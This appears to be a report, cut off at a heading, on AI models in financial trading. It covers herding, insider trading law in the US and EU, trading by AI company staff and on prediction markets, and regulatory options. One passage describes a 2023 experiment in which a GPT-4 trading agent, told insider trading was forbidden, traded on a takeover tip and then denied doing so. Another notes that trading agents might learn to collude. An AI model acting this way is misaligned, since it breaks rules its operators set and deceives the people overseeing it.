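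Choosing a different model may not help much if the leading models usually agree. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 usually agreed on earnings, although two models can agree often because both are right. Xiaoxue He suspects that private investors who use ChatGPT overreact in the same way, which may be an example of the risk that traders act alike. However, hedge funds that used older kinds of AI do not seem to have traded alike. What a firm asks a model, and what it does with the answer, may matter as much as which model it uses.

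The Bank of England has warned about this risk several times in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said AI trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said such agents could also collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). For example, agents that set prices for market makers might learn to keep spreads wide without anyone telling them to.

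In its November assessment, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. It concluded that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

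This warning is about the future, since the committee believes that firms still make limited use of AI agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. In an October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies how AI portfolio managers behave in simulated markets.

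Restricting access to a model limits how many firms can make the same mistake, but not necessarily how much money they trade on it, because the few firms with access may be very large. Anthropic's current arrangement does little to reduce the risk of similar trading, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model.

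## Is trading on a stronger model's output insider trading?

A fund that gives public documents to a restricted AI model and trades on the output is very unlikely to break insider trading law in the United States or the European Union. US law requires a breach of duty, and EU law protects research based on publicly available data. The trading may be illegal if confidential information enters the model, or if the fund gets access by deceiving someone.

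Suppose a fund gives a restricted model ten years of a company's published accounts. The model works out from a few footnotes that the company will soon have to write off a large loan. The fund sells the shares short before anyone else notices. It has received no confidential information, and the model's developer allows customers to use the model for investing.

### The US test

No US statute expressly bans insider trading. Courts developed the ban from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, found no statute or SEC rule on insider trading with AI as of 2026, so the general rules apply. The table shows the requirements listed by Michael and colleagues and how they apply to the fund.

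| Requirement | Does the fund meet it? |
|---|---|
| A purchase or sale of securities | Yes, it sells shares short |
| Trading "on the basis of" the information | Yes, it acts on the model's conclusion |
| Material nonpublic information (MNPI) | Arguable, since the accounts are public but the conclusion is not |
| Breach of a duty of trust or confidence | No, it owes nobody such a duty |
| Intent to deceive or manipulate | No, it deceives nobody |

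Even if a court decided that the model's conclusion was material nonpublic information (MNPI), the fund would not be liable for insider trading, because it breached no duty. This follows from three Supreme Court cases.

The defendant in the US Supreme Court case *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) worked for a printing firm that handled announcements of takeover bids. The documents left out the companies' names or used false ones, but Chiarella identified the targets from other details. He bought their shares and made just over $30,000 in 14 months. The Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship with the people who sold him the shares, and so no duty to tell them what he knew. Possessing nonpublic market information does not create such a duty, and not every unfair advantage is fraud.

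A lower court had wanted to impose a duty on anyone who regularly receives MNPI, including people in "strategic places in the market mechanism". The Supreme Court rejected this, saying that a duty comes from a relationship between the parties, not from a person's ability to get information because of their position in the market. This makes it hard to argue that access to a restricted model creates a duty to other traders. The fund also has a stronger case than Chiarella, because he made his deductions from confidential documents.

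The US Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) concerned an analyst, Raymond Dirks, who learned from a former officer of an insurance company that the company had fraudulently inflated its assets. Dirks investigated and told clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. The SEC censured Dirks, but the Court ruled in his favour. It held that the law does not require all traders to have equal information. Someone who receives a tip takes on an insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Whether there was a breach depends largely on whether the insider benefited personally.

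Even Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented in both cases, accepted that traders need not disclose what they learn honestly through "diligence or acumen". Using a better model to analyze companies' public financial statements seems to fit that description.

The third case, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), extended the law to people outside the company whose shares they trade. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million, according to the judgment on FindLaw. O'Hagan had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had secretly used information that belonged to his firm's client. The Court held that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty owed to its source, which is called misappropriation, is fraud.

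The Court accepted in *O'Hagan* that some investors will always know more than others. It objected to misappropriation partly because the practice puts other investors at a disadvantage that they cannot overcome "with research or skill". A critic of restricted models could cite that phrase, since an investor without access may be unable to match the strongest model by working harder. But the Court was explaining why misappropriation harms investors, and it did not make every such advantage illegal.

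The rules are stricter for tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The SEC's Rule 14e-3(a) bans trading on material nonpublic information about such an offer even if the trader owes nobody a duty. It applies if the trader knows or should know that the information came from the bidder, the target or someone working for them. A model's prediction of a bid from public documents doesn't come from any of these sources, so the rule should not apply.

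### Combining small pieces of information

Investors often combine public information with small private details. Under the mosaic theory, this is legal in the US even if the final conclusion would move the share price, as long as no single piece is both material and nonpublic. Michael and colleagues add that the trader must not break any restriction on the data's use. A fund could therefore combine card-spending data with a company's published accounts if the seller's terms allow trading on the data.

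The mosaic theory does not protect someone who has also received a real tip. In *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, Axelrod and Engelmyer name Raj Rajaratnam, Rajat Gupta and Doug Whitman as prominent defendants who relied on it and lost.

Stronger models could make it harder to say which details are material. A supplier's delivery schedule might mean nothing to an ordinary investor but let a very capable model estimate a company's sales. Materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, which suggests the schedule alone is immaterial. A court might disagree if investors commonly had models that could make this estimate.

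### The EU test

The EU's rules are in the Market Abuse Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Article 7 defines inside information. For shares, it is information that:

- is precise;
- has not been made public;
- relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities;
- would probably have a significant effect on their price if it became public.

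Article 8 prohibits a person who possesses inside information from using it to trade. The EU test is broader than the US one because it doesn't require a breach of duty, so Chiarella could not have defended himself in Europe by showing that he had no relationship with the sellers.

The fund's conclusion about the loan could well meet the definition. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, argue that an AI system's output is nonpublic if only its user can see it. If it is also precise and likely to move the price, it generally counts as inside information under Article 7. The prediction of a particular write-off could be precise enough, though a vague opinion that the shares look expensive might not be.

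The fund's main protection is Recital 28, one of the numbered explanations that precede the EU regulation's articles. It provides that analysis of data open to the public "should not per se be regarded as inside information". Poelzig and Dittrich conclude that the ban does not cover what an AI system works out from such data. They argue that although a recital is not binding, courts must take it into account when interpreting Article 8.

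They count data as publicly available if the public can obtain them by observation without violating anyone's rights to privacy, property or confidentiality. They quote an example from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which a train passenger sees a factory on fire and tells a broker to sell the owner's shares. The passenger has used public information, even though few other investors were on the train.

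It doesn't matter that most investors could not afford to collect or analyze the data. Perhaps only large institutions can process satellite images of every supermarket car park in a country, but anyone may legally do so. Poelzig and Dittrich therefore treat legal rather than actual availability as decisive. In a summary of their article, they describe the requirement as a "theoretical possibility" of obtaining the data.

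Recital 28 has an exception for research that the market routinely expects and that helps to set prices, and for the views of recognised commentators or institutions. Suppose a bank's widely followed analysts use a restricted model to write a report on a company. Someone who trades on the report before the bank publishes it might be using inside information, even if every fact in the report is public. The fund in the example keeps its analysis private and the market does not expect to see it, so the exception should not apply.

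The EU exemption may be narrower than the US mosaic theory, because Recital 28 mentions only publicly available data. If a fund combines published accounts with private details that are individually unimportant, the US theory can protect its conclusion. The recital does not clearly cover that conclusion, which might count as inside information in the EU if it is precise and price-sensitive.

### What if nobody else can buy the model?

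Poelzig and Dittrich justify the research exemption on the grounds that every investor can do the research or hire qualified people to do it. That is true of a satellite survey or a model sold to the public. It was less true of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when no investor outside a small group could have paid for an analysis by the model and its users were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity work.

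The exemption probably still applies when a model is not for sale, because Recital 28 is about whether the data is available, not whether the tool is. Funds have long had advantages that others can't buy, such as a brilliant analyst who works for only one employer. Competitors can also study the same accounts with their own staff and weaker models, and might reach the same conclusion.

The argument for the exemption is weakest if no other person or model could realistically reach that conclusion. Under Recital 24, the regulation is meant to assure investors that they will be "placed on an equal footing". A regulator could argue that an exclusive model defeats this purpose, and the words "per se" in Recital 28 leave some room for exceptions. The fund would still have the stronger case, because it broke no confidence and used documents that anyone could read. Poelzig and Dittrich want the EU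 to write the exemption into the regulation's binding articles, which would give such funds more certainty.

### Would the fund be a structural insider?

Yadav argues in *Insider Trading and Market Structure* that the law already allows something very like insider trading. Yadav describes "structural insiders," high-speed traders whose lawful place in the market's design gives them first access to information. They rent space for their computers beside the exchange's, buy its most detailed data and program their computers to react at once. They have often acted on a price by the time it reaches the public feed.

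In one of Yadav's examples, a mutual fund wants 100,000 shares and buys the first 10,000 on one exchange for $100 each. A high-speed trader sees the order, buys the remaining 90,000 on other exchanges and sells them to the fund for slightly more. The fund loses part of the reward for its research. If this happens often enough, Yadav argues, investors may do less research or avoid public exchanges, as they might if company insiders kept profiting at their expense.

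US insider trading law does not cover these traders, because they owe no duty to the shareholders of the companies they trade and deceive nobody. Exchanges advertise the services openly, and the SEC reviews the arrangements for placing computers beside an exchange. Yadav does not accuse the traders of breaking the law, but considers it incoherent to protect investors from corporate insiders and not from these traders.

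An obvious reply is that anyone can buy the same services. Yadav sees much merit in this, but objects that investors who rely on the public feed almost always see outdated prices. Other investors have to spend more just to keep up, although securities law aims to make information cheap.

Yadav's argument extends to restricted models in some ways. Users of these models might also win repeatedly because of their position, which would reduce the reward for other investors' research. Access could be even less equal, because other investors might not be able to buy it. The SEC reviews exchanges' arrangements and invites public comment, whereas an AI company can choose its customers privately.

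But Yadav's high-speed traders mostly react sooner to information that would have reached prices anyway, and some profit by detecting the orders of investors who did the research. A fund with a stronger model does its own research and could make prices accurate much sooner, so the case for tolerating its advantage is stronger.

The comparison is useful for deciding what the law should be, but it does not show that the fund would be breaking existing law. Under *Chiarella*, a trader's place in the market does not by itself create a duty in US law. Poelzig and Dittrich likewise reject the idea that processing published information faster and more thoroughly than humans makes someone a structural insider.

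*High Frequency Trading, Electronic Frontrunning and Structural Insider Trading* (Boonen, 2017) applies Yadav's idea to EU law and also finds that high-speed traders do not break the ban. The orders they detect are already in the market, and information can be public even if investors have to pay for it. Boonen adds that the means of access are "accessible to everyone able to afford them". That might not be true of a restricted model, but the fund's published accounts are available to everyone.

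### When confidential information enters the model

Suppose a bank's merger advisers upload documents about a client's secret takeover plan to an AI system that the bank's traders also use. A trader asks for investment ideas, and the system recommends shares in the target. The recommendation rests on inside information, though it may look like ordinary research.

In the US, the outcome could depend on which court hears the case. The federal appeals court covering New York has held that prosecutors need only show that a defendant knowingly possessed MNPI when trading, while appeals courts elsewhere have required proof that the defendant used it. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 says that being aware of the information is enough, but not every court has followed the rule, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now be more willing to decide for themselves,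 because the Supreme Court has ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

If the trader did not know about the documents, intent would be hard to prove. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look instead at the people who designed, approved and supervised the system. The bank could be at risk if those people knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the system could use MNPI in breach of a duty. US brokers and investment advisers must also have reasonable policies to prevent the misuse of MNPI, so the SEC could act over poor controls even if nobody traded.

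EU law might be tougher on the bank. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that a firm possesses any inside information that enters its AI system, even if no employee reads it. If the firm then trades the shares, the law presumes that it used the information. The firm can try to prove otherwise, but this is difficult when nobody can reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

Poelzig and Dittrich propose a defence for firms that build effective safeguards into their systems. Article 9(1) already protects companies that take proper steps to stop employees from misusing inside information, and they would extend this protection to autonomous AI. No court is known to have adopted the proposal.

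Telling a model not to use inside information may not prevent it from doing so. In a 2023 laboratory experiment that Poelzig and Dittrich describe, researchers had a version of GPT-4 act as a stock trader and told it that trading on inside information was prohibited. When it received a tip about a takeover, it bought the target's shares, then denied having used the tip.

If a developer trained a model on confidential company documents, the model's answer could contain inside information even if the user supplied only public accounts, and the research exemption might then not apply. A user with no reason to suspect this would have a good defence, because Recital 26 refers to people who know, or ought to have known, that they have inside information.

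A trader could also use AI to hide ordinary insider trading. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe someone who receives a tip, asks an AI system to analyze the company and then claims to have traded on the analysis. That claim could help in a court that requires proof that the trader used the tip, but not in one that requires only knowing possession of it. It might also create enough doubt to prevent a criminal conviction.

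### Using a cybersecurity model to trade

Suppose a bank's contract lets it use a restricted model only for cyber defence, as Anthropic required with Mythos Preview. Its trading desk secretly uses the model to analyze published accounts and trades on the results. The bank has broken the contract, but it is much less clear that it has committed insider trading.

The misappropriation theory requires the bank to have misused confidential information that belonged to someone else. In *O'Hagan*, that information was the client's plan to bid for Pillsbury, which the client alone had the right to use. The model's analysis did not exist until the desk asked for it, and it came from public accounts. The desk trades on this analysis, not on the model itself, which the developer owns. A prosecutor would have a better argument if the contract made the developer the owner of the model's answers and required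 customers to keep them confidential.

The theory also requires deception, and breaking a promise is not always deceptive. The Supreme Court said in *O'Hagan* that Section 10(b) does not cover every breach of fiduciary duty, so it is unlikely to cover every breach of a software contract. If the bank told the developer that its desk would trade on the model's answers, there would be no deception, even if the developer objected.

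Secret use is closer to what O'Hagan did. But O'Hagan was a lawyer, and a client had trusted his firm with a secret, while the bank is a customer using a supplier's product. A promise to keep information confidential can create the necessary duty, but it is unsettled whether a promise to use a tool for only one purpose can do the same.

The bank would face more legal risk if it had lied to get access, promising to use the model only for cyber defence when it already planned to trade. That lie would plainly be deceptive, and a federal appeals court has held that even a hacker with no fiduciary duty can be liable for stealing information and trading on it. The bank's case differs, though, because the hacker stole information that already existed, while the bank would have obtained a tool.

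The deception also has to be "in connection with" a securities trade. In *O'Hagan*, the government accepted that the theory would not cover someone who tricks a lender into making a loan and buys shares with the money. That fraud is complete when the borrower gets the money, which could have paid for many other things. Access to a general-purpose model resembles the loan, since the desk's bank could also use the model to write software or draft contracts. A prosecutor could answer that the desk deceived the developer again each time it secretly used the model to choose a trade.

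The insider trading case against the desk looks weak under US law. After *O'Hagan*, Nagy argued in *Reframing the Misappropriation Theory of Insider Trading Liability* that the Court's version of the theory was too narrow and would frustrate some prosecutions. A prosecution for misusing a restricted model could be one of them. The developer could still end the bank's access or sue it for breach of contract.

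The desk would probably be safe under the EU's insider trading rules too, because misusing the model does not make published accounts private. A regulator might point to Recital 31, which allows traders to act on their own plans and strategies but protects only those who behave in a "fit and proper manner". But that requirement would probably not turn a breach of contract into insider trading when the trader has no inside information.

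The bank faces a greater legal risk if it uses the model for its permitted purpose and then trades on what it finds. Suppose its security team finds a serious flaw in a listed company's software, and its trading desk sells the company's shares short before the flaw becomes public. The desk is trading on a new and possibly material fact. If the bank had promised the software company or the AI developer to keep such findings confidential, secretly trading on them could be misappropriation under US law.

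If the bank had made no such promise and had found the flaw by testing software that anyone can buy, it could argue in both jurisdictions that this was legitimate research. That argument would fail in the EU if the team had found the flaw in confidential source code, because the research exemption covers only publicly available data.

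## What may AI company insiders trade on?

Employees of an AI company may know when its next model will go on sale and what it will be able to do. In the United States, an employee who secretly uses this information to trade other companies' shares probably breaks the law if the information is important enough, though an appeals court is still considering the legal theory behind such cases. The AI company itself could probably trade on its own release plans under US law, but EU law is stricter. There is no public evidence that any leading AI company trades on its release plans.

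### How AI releases move other companies' shares

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts and does other legal tasks. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells a large legal database, fell about 16%. Shares in two competitors, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, fell about 14% and 13%.

The legal tool may not have caused all of this. Software and data companies' shares had been falling for weeks because investors feared competition from AI. Shares in companies that sell no legal services, such as the credit-data firm Experian, also fell that Tuesday. The tool had been public for all of Monday, so a trader who understood its importance could have profited without inside knowledge.

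On 23 February, Anthropic published a blog post about using its Claude Code tool to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM mainframes. IBM's shares fell about 13% that day, their largest one-day drop since 2000. The US market fell about 1%, amid worries about tariffs and a widely shared essay imagining an economic crisis caused by AI, but these worries do not explain why IBM fell so much further. AI tools, including one that IBM sold, could already translate COBOL, so the post may have drawn investors' attention to a threat that was already public.

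Even an insider may wrongly guess which way a stock will move. Cybersecurity shares fell in late March after a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos, then rose in April when Anthropic announced the model and shared it with security companies. An employee who knew only how well the model could hack might have bet against companies that turned out to be Anthropic's partners.

### When is a release inside information about another company?

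Material nonpublic information (MNPI) about a company can come from outside the company. O'Hagan, for example, traded on a bidder's plans for Pillsbury. Information about Anthropic's unreleased legal tool could likewise have been MNPI about Thomson Reuters if it was important enough to be material.

To decide whether information about an uncertain event is material, US courts weigh the event's probability against its likely effect. Suppose an employee knew about the legal tool in January and thought it had a one in ten chance of cutting Thomson Reuters' share price by 16%. The expected fall is 1.6%, which may or may not be material. The legal question is how important the information was when the employee traded, even if it looks obviously important after the shares have fallen 16%. Most releases move other companies' shares far less than this, so knowing that a slightly better model is due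 next month may not be material to any of those companies.

Knowledge of an AI company's contracts can be much easier to classify. Kahn's *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes the share prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October. The prospectus includes a $161 billion leasing deal with the chip company Broadcom and $110 billion of data centre capacity from Amazon. An employee who learned of a contract this large before its announcement would have direct information about the supplier's future sales.

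Redwood Research guesses that working inside an AI company is about as useful as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months later. The estimate concerns information useful for AI safety, so it is only a loose guide to trading. Some secrets have lasted longer than that: OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Redwood Research thinks competition has since shortened these leads, but expects them to grow again if one company pulls far enough ahead to delay its releases.

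Employees can also misjudge what they know. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, according to Redwood Research, so they might not have traded on it profitably.

### Shadow trading and the Panuwat case

Shadow trading is the use of confidential information about one company to trade the shares of another. *Court Upholds SEC's Victory in "Shadow Trading" Case* (Proskauer, 2024) explains that news about the first company has a "spillover" effect on the second company's share price. The leading US case is *SEC v. Panuwat*.

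In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Within minutes he bought options that would gain value if shares in Incyte, another drug company, went up. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when Pfizer and Medivation announced the deal, apparently because investors saw Incyte as a more likely takeover target.

The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021, and in April 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. That September the judge refused him a new trial and imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, the legal maximum of three times his profit of about $107,000. The Justice Department did not bring criminal charges, according to Freshfields.

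The SEC argued that Panuwat had breached his duty to Medivation by misusing its information. Nobody at Incyte had told him anything, and he owed its shareholders no duty. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading* reports that the trial judge accepted that news about Medivation could be material to Incyte because the two companies belonged to a small, connected part of the industry.

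The main dispute is over Medivation's trading policy. The policy barred employees from using the company's confidential information to trade in "another publicly traded company", then mentioned significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that this list was complete and that Incyte was none of these, since it and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge ruled that the listed categories were only examples.

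The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording clearly favoured Panuwat, while Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat's arguments. Akin Gump expects him to win at most a new trial. No ruling is known yet. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory.

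The SEC also argues that Panuwat owed a duty simply because Medivation had entrusted him with a secret. VanDyke asked which should prevail if an employer's written policy permits a trade but this general duty forbids it. The answer would matter to the staff of an AI company whose policy mentioned only its own or its partners' shares.

OpenAI's policy seems to leave less room for Panuwat's defence. A spokesperson said it prohibits employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". If the full policy is that broad, an employee who secretly traded on knowledge of an unannounced model could not defend the trade by arguing that the policy didn't list the company whose securities they traded.

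EU law covers shadow trading more easily because it doesn't require a breach of duty, and inside information only has to relate "indirectly" to the company whose shares someone trades. An employee who shorted Wolters Kluwer's Amsterdam-listed shares before the legal tool came out could have broken EU law regardless of Anthropic's policy, if the information was precise and price-sensitive enough.

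### Would the current SEC bring another case?

The SEC may be reluctant to bring another shadow trading case. Michael and colleagues write that "some might say" the current SEC is less interested in novel theories like this one. *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* (Hodgkins) describes a drastic decline in enforcement as the agency concentrates on fraud rather than technical violations. But insider trading is a kind of fraud, and the SEC was still defending its victory over Panuwat in June 2026.

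Even if the SEC is lenient now, a future SEC could pursue trades that employees make today. The agency sued Panuwat five years after his trades.

### Bets on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. This suits an AI company insider, who can buy a contract on a model's release date without having to guess how the release will affect share prices.

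OpenAI's dismissal of an employee over such trading became public in early 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The finding comes from the company's own investigation rather than a court, and no criminal charges are known.

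Other insiders may have traded too. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on subjects such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. These positions don't prove insider trading, since some of the bettors may have guessed well.

The most advanced criminal case against a technology employee concerns Google's search data. On 27 May 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used confidential data to bet on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. One alleged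 bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025.

Spagnuolo faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Commodities fraud carries up to 10 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to 20 each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him the same day, as Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) reports.

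An FBI official accused Spagnuolo of abusing "elevated access", but Google said the tool he used was available to all its employees, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Whether his access was elevated may not matter much legally, because information can be confidential even if thousands of colleagues can see it. Prosecutors say the tool displayed a "Google Confidential" banner.

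On 2 September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They did not flatly deny that he had profited from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They made three main arguments:

- **The bets were gambling.** The commodities charge depends on the contracts being swaps, a type of derivative that can include contracts on events with economic consequences. The lawyers say that counting bets on search rankings as swaps would turn even a charity raffle into a financial instrument.
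- **US law does not apply.** Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich, and he allegedly used a version of Polymarket that is closed to Americans and nominally run from Panama. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, also see the limited reach of US law as a hurdle that prosecutors must clear.
- **The information was worthless to Google.** The lawyers say it had no commercial value to the company.

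No ruling on the motion is known, and the allegations remain unproven.

Prosecutors have defended a broad definition of swaps in the parallel case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier who has pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. They argue that contracts on the capture "are inherently economic" and so count as swaps, according to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026).

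Even if Spagnuolo wins, an AI employee who bet on a model's release might still be liable. A major release can affect the sales and share prices of several companies, so its economic consequences are much clearer than those of a celebrity's search ranking. The release date is also plainly valuable to the developer. An employee living in the US could not make a comparable argument about foreign trading.

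### Could an AI company trade for itself?

Suppose an AI company used an unreleased model to analyze public accounts and traded on the results. Its legal position would be at least as good as that of a fund that did the same with a restricted model, because the company owns its model and breaks no promise to a supplier.

An employee who secretly did the same for personal gain would be in a weaker position. Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and the employer would probably own any analysis they produced with its internal model. Their conduct would resemble O'Hagan's more than a customer's breach of a software contract would.

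The company could also trade on its own secrets, for example by selling Thomson Reuters' shares short before releasing a legal tool. This would probably be legal in the US, because the company owes Thomson Reuters' shareholders no duty and cannot misappropriate information from itself. It would lose this protection if it traded on a secret that a partner had shared in confidence, such as a chipmaker's production problems.

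In the EU, the same trade could be insider dealing, because the law applies regardless of who owns the information. The EU regulation lets traders carry out their own decisions to buy or sell securities, but a decision to release a product is not such a decision.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, has the clearest opportunity to trade in this way, but there is no public evidence that it traded ahead of DeepSeek's releases.

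The possible profits are large enough to be tempting. In the earlier example, a trader with a small exclusive signal made roughly $750,000 a year in the average US stock. If an AI company could earn that in 4,000 stocks, it would make $3 billion a year. That is optimistic, since the example's numbers are invented and the trading would need a lot of capital. For comparison, Kahn reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026.

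But trading against customers could cost an AI company more than the trades earned. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can easily switch to competing models, while non-cancelable contracts commit the company to most of its costs. Investment firms would have a reason to leave, and other customers might wonder how the company was using their information.

### What funds' prompts reveal

A fund's prompts can show its AI provider which companies the fund is studying, what it thinks of them and sometimes what it is about to buy. Suppose the fund is planning an order that will raise a share's price by 2%. If the provider bought $50 million of the shares first, it could make up to $1 million, and the fund would pay more for the shares it buys.

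Trading on a fund's prompts would be much riskier legally than trading on the AI provider's own release plans, because information about the fund's intentions belongs to the fund. If the contract requires the provider to keep prompts confidential, secretly trading on them looks like misappropriation, whether the company or an employee acting alone does it. No AI provider is publicly known to have traded on customers' prompts.

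Anthropic says it does not train new models on the prompts it keeps for 30 days, but someone could still trade on the information in them. A fund therefore also depends on its contract's limits on uses other than training and on controls over which employees can read its prompts.

Combined data could be valuable even if nobody read an individual prompt. If 40 funds began asking about the same bank one morning, the provider would know that many funds were interested in it, while each fund would know only about its own interest. Spagnuolo's case involves this kind of information, since Google's search rankings combine the queries of many users. An employee who secretly traded on such totals could face similar charges. But if the contract let the provider use anonymous statistics for any purpose, it would be hard to show under US law that the provider had breached a duty by trading on them itself.

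## What could regulators and AI developers do?

No financial regulator is known to have proposed a rule on unequal access to AI models for trading. The least burdensome useful steps would probably be to bar firms from trading with a model they received early for another purpose, and to require them to tell regulators about early access. Requiring developers to give every financial firm the same model at the same time would be much more burdensome and could give more people access to a dangerous model.

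### What authorities are doing now

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop brokers and investment advisers from using AI and similar technology to influence customers for the firm's benefit, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). A trading app, for example, might use AI to nudge people into trading more often. The rule would not have affected who gets the strongest models. The SEC withdrew it and 13 other proposals in June 2025, and would have to issue a new proposal if it wanted to act, according to the notice on the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

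In 2024, majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined how six hedge funds, including Citadel and Renaissance Technologies, used AI. Several funds said their systems were not AI, although all the systems met a definition that Congress had written into law. The staff recommended common definitions, risk assessments, standard audits and records of trades that involve AI, but made no recommendation on unequal access to AI.

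In June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about AI agents that private investors can connect to their brokerage accounts (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether similar agents might trade as a herd, and when an AI developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They did not ask about unequal access to models. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

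In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has focused on how firms control their trading systems. In February 2026 it issued non-binding guidance on algorithmic trading, in which a computer sets the timing, price, size or another detail of an order (ESMA, 2026). Firms must test these systems before using them and after any material change. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model or replace an outside supplier (text reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). A firm that switched an automated strategy to a restricted model would probably need to test it again. But these rules don't apply if the model only suggests a trade and a person decides on the order and places it.

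The EU's AI Act adds little, because lawmakers deliberately left securities trading out of its high-risk category, as Poelzig and Dittrich point out.

In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together national regulators, published a non-binding toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. It covers firms' governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record keeping, and suggests ways to track AI use, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

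The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published the outcome of its Mills Review in July. The review predicts that AI will reshape competition and market power, but it concerns retail finance (Lewis Silkin, *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change*, 2026).

The clearest official call for equal access was about cyber defence. In April 2026, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said of Mythos that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, according to teiss' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

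### Seven options

| Option | Harm it could reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | None directly | Any harm continues, and nobody measures it |
| Limits on how firms use a restricted model | Trading by firms that received the model for other work | Monitoring and false alarms |
| Trading bans for AI companies and their staff | Trading on unreleased models, release plans and customers' prompts | Less freedom for staff, and disputes over which companies count |
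| Simultaneous release to all financial firms | Head starts of weeks or months | Slower or riskier releases |
| Equal terms for access | Favouritism between similar firms | Vetting, and rationing when computing power is short |
| Disclosure to regulators | Secrecy and lack of evidence | Paperwork and the risk of leaks |
| Competition law | Long-lasting exclusion by a dominant developer | Years of litigation |

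### The case for no new rule

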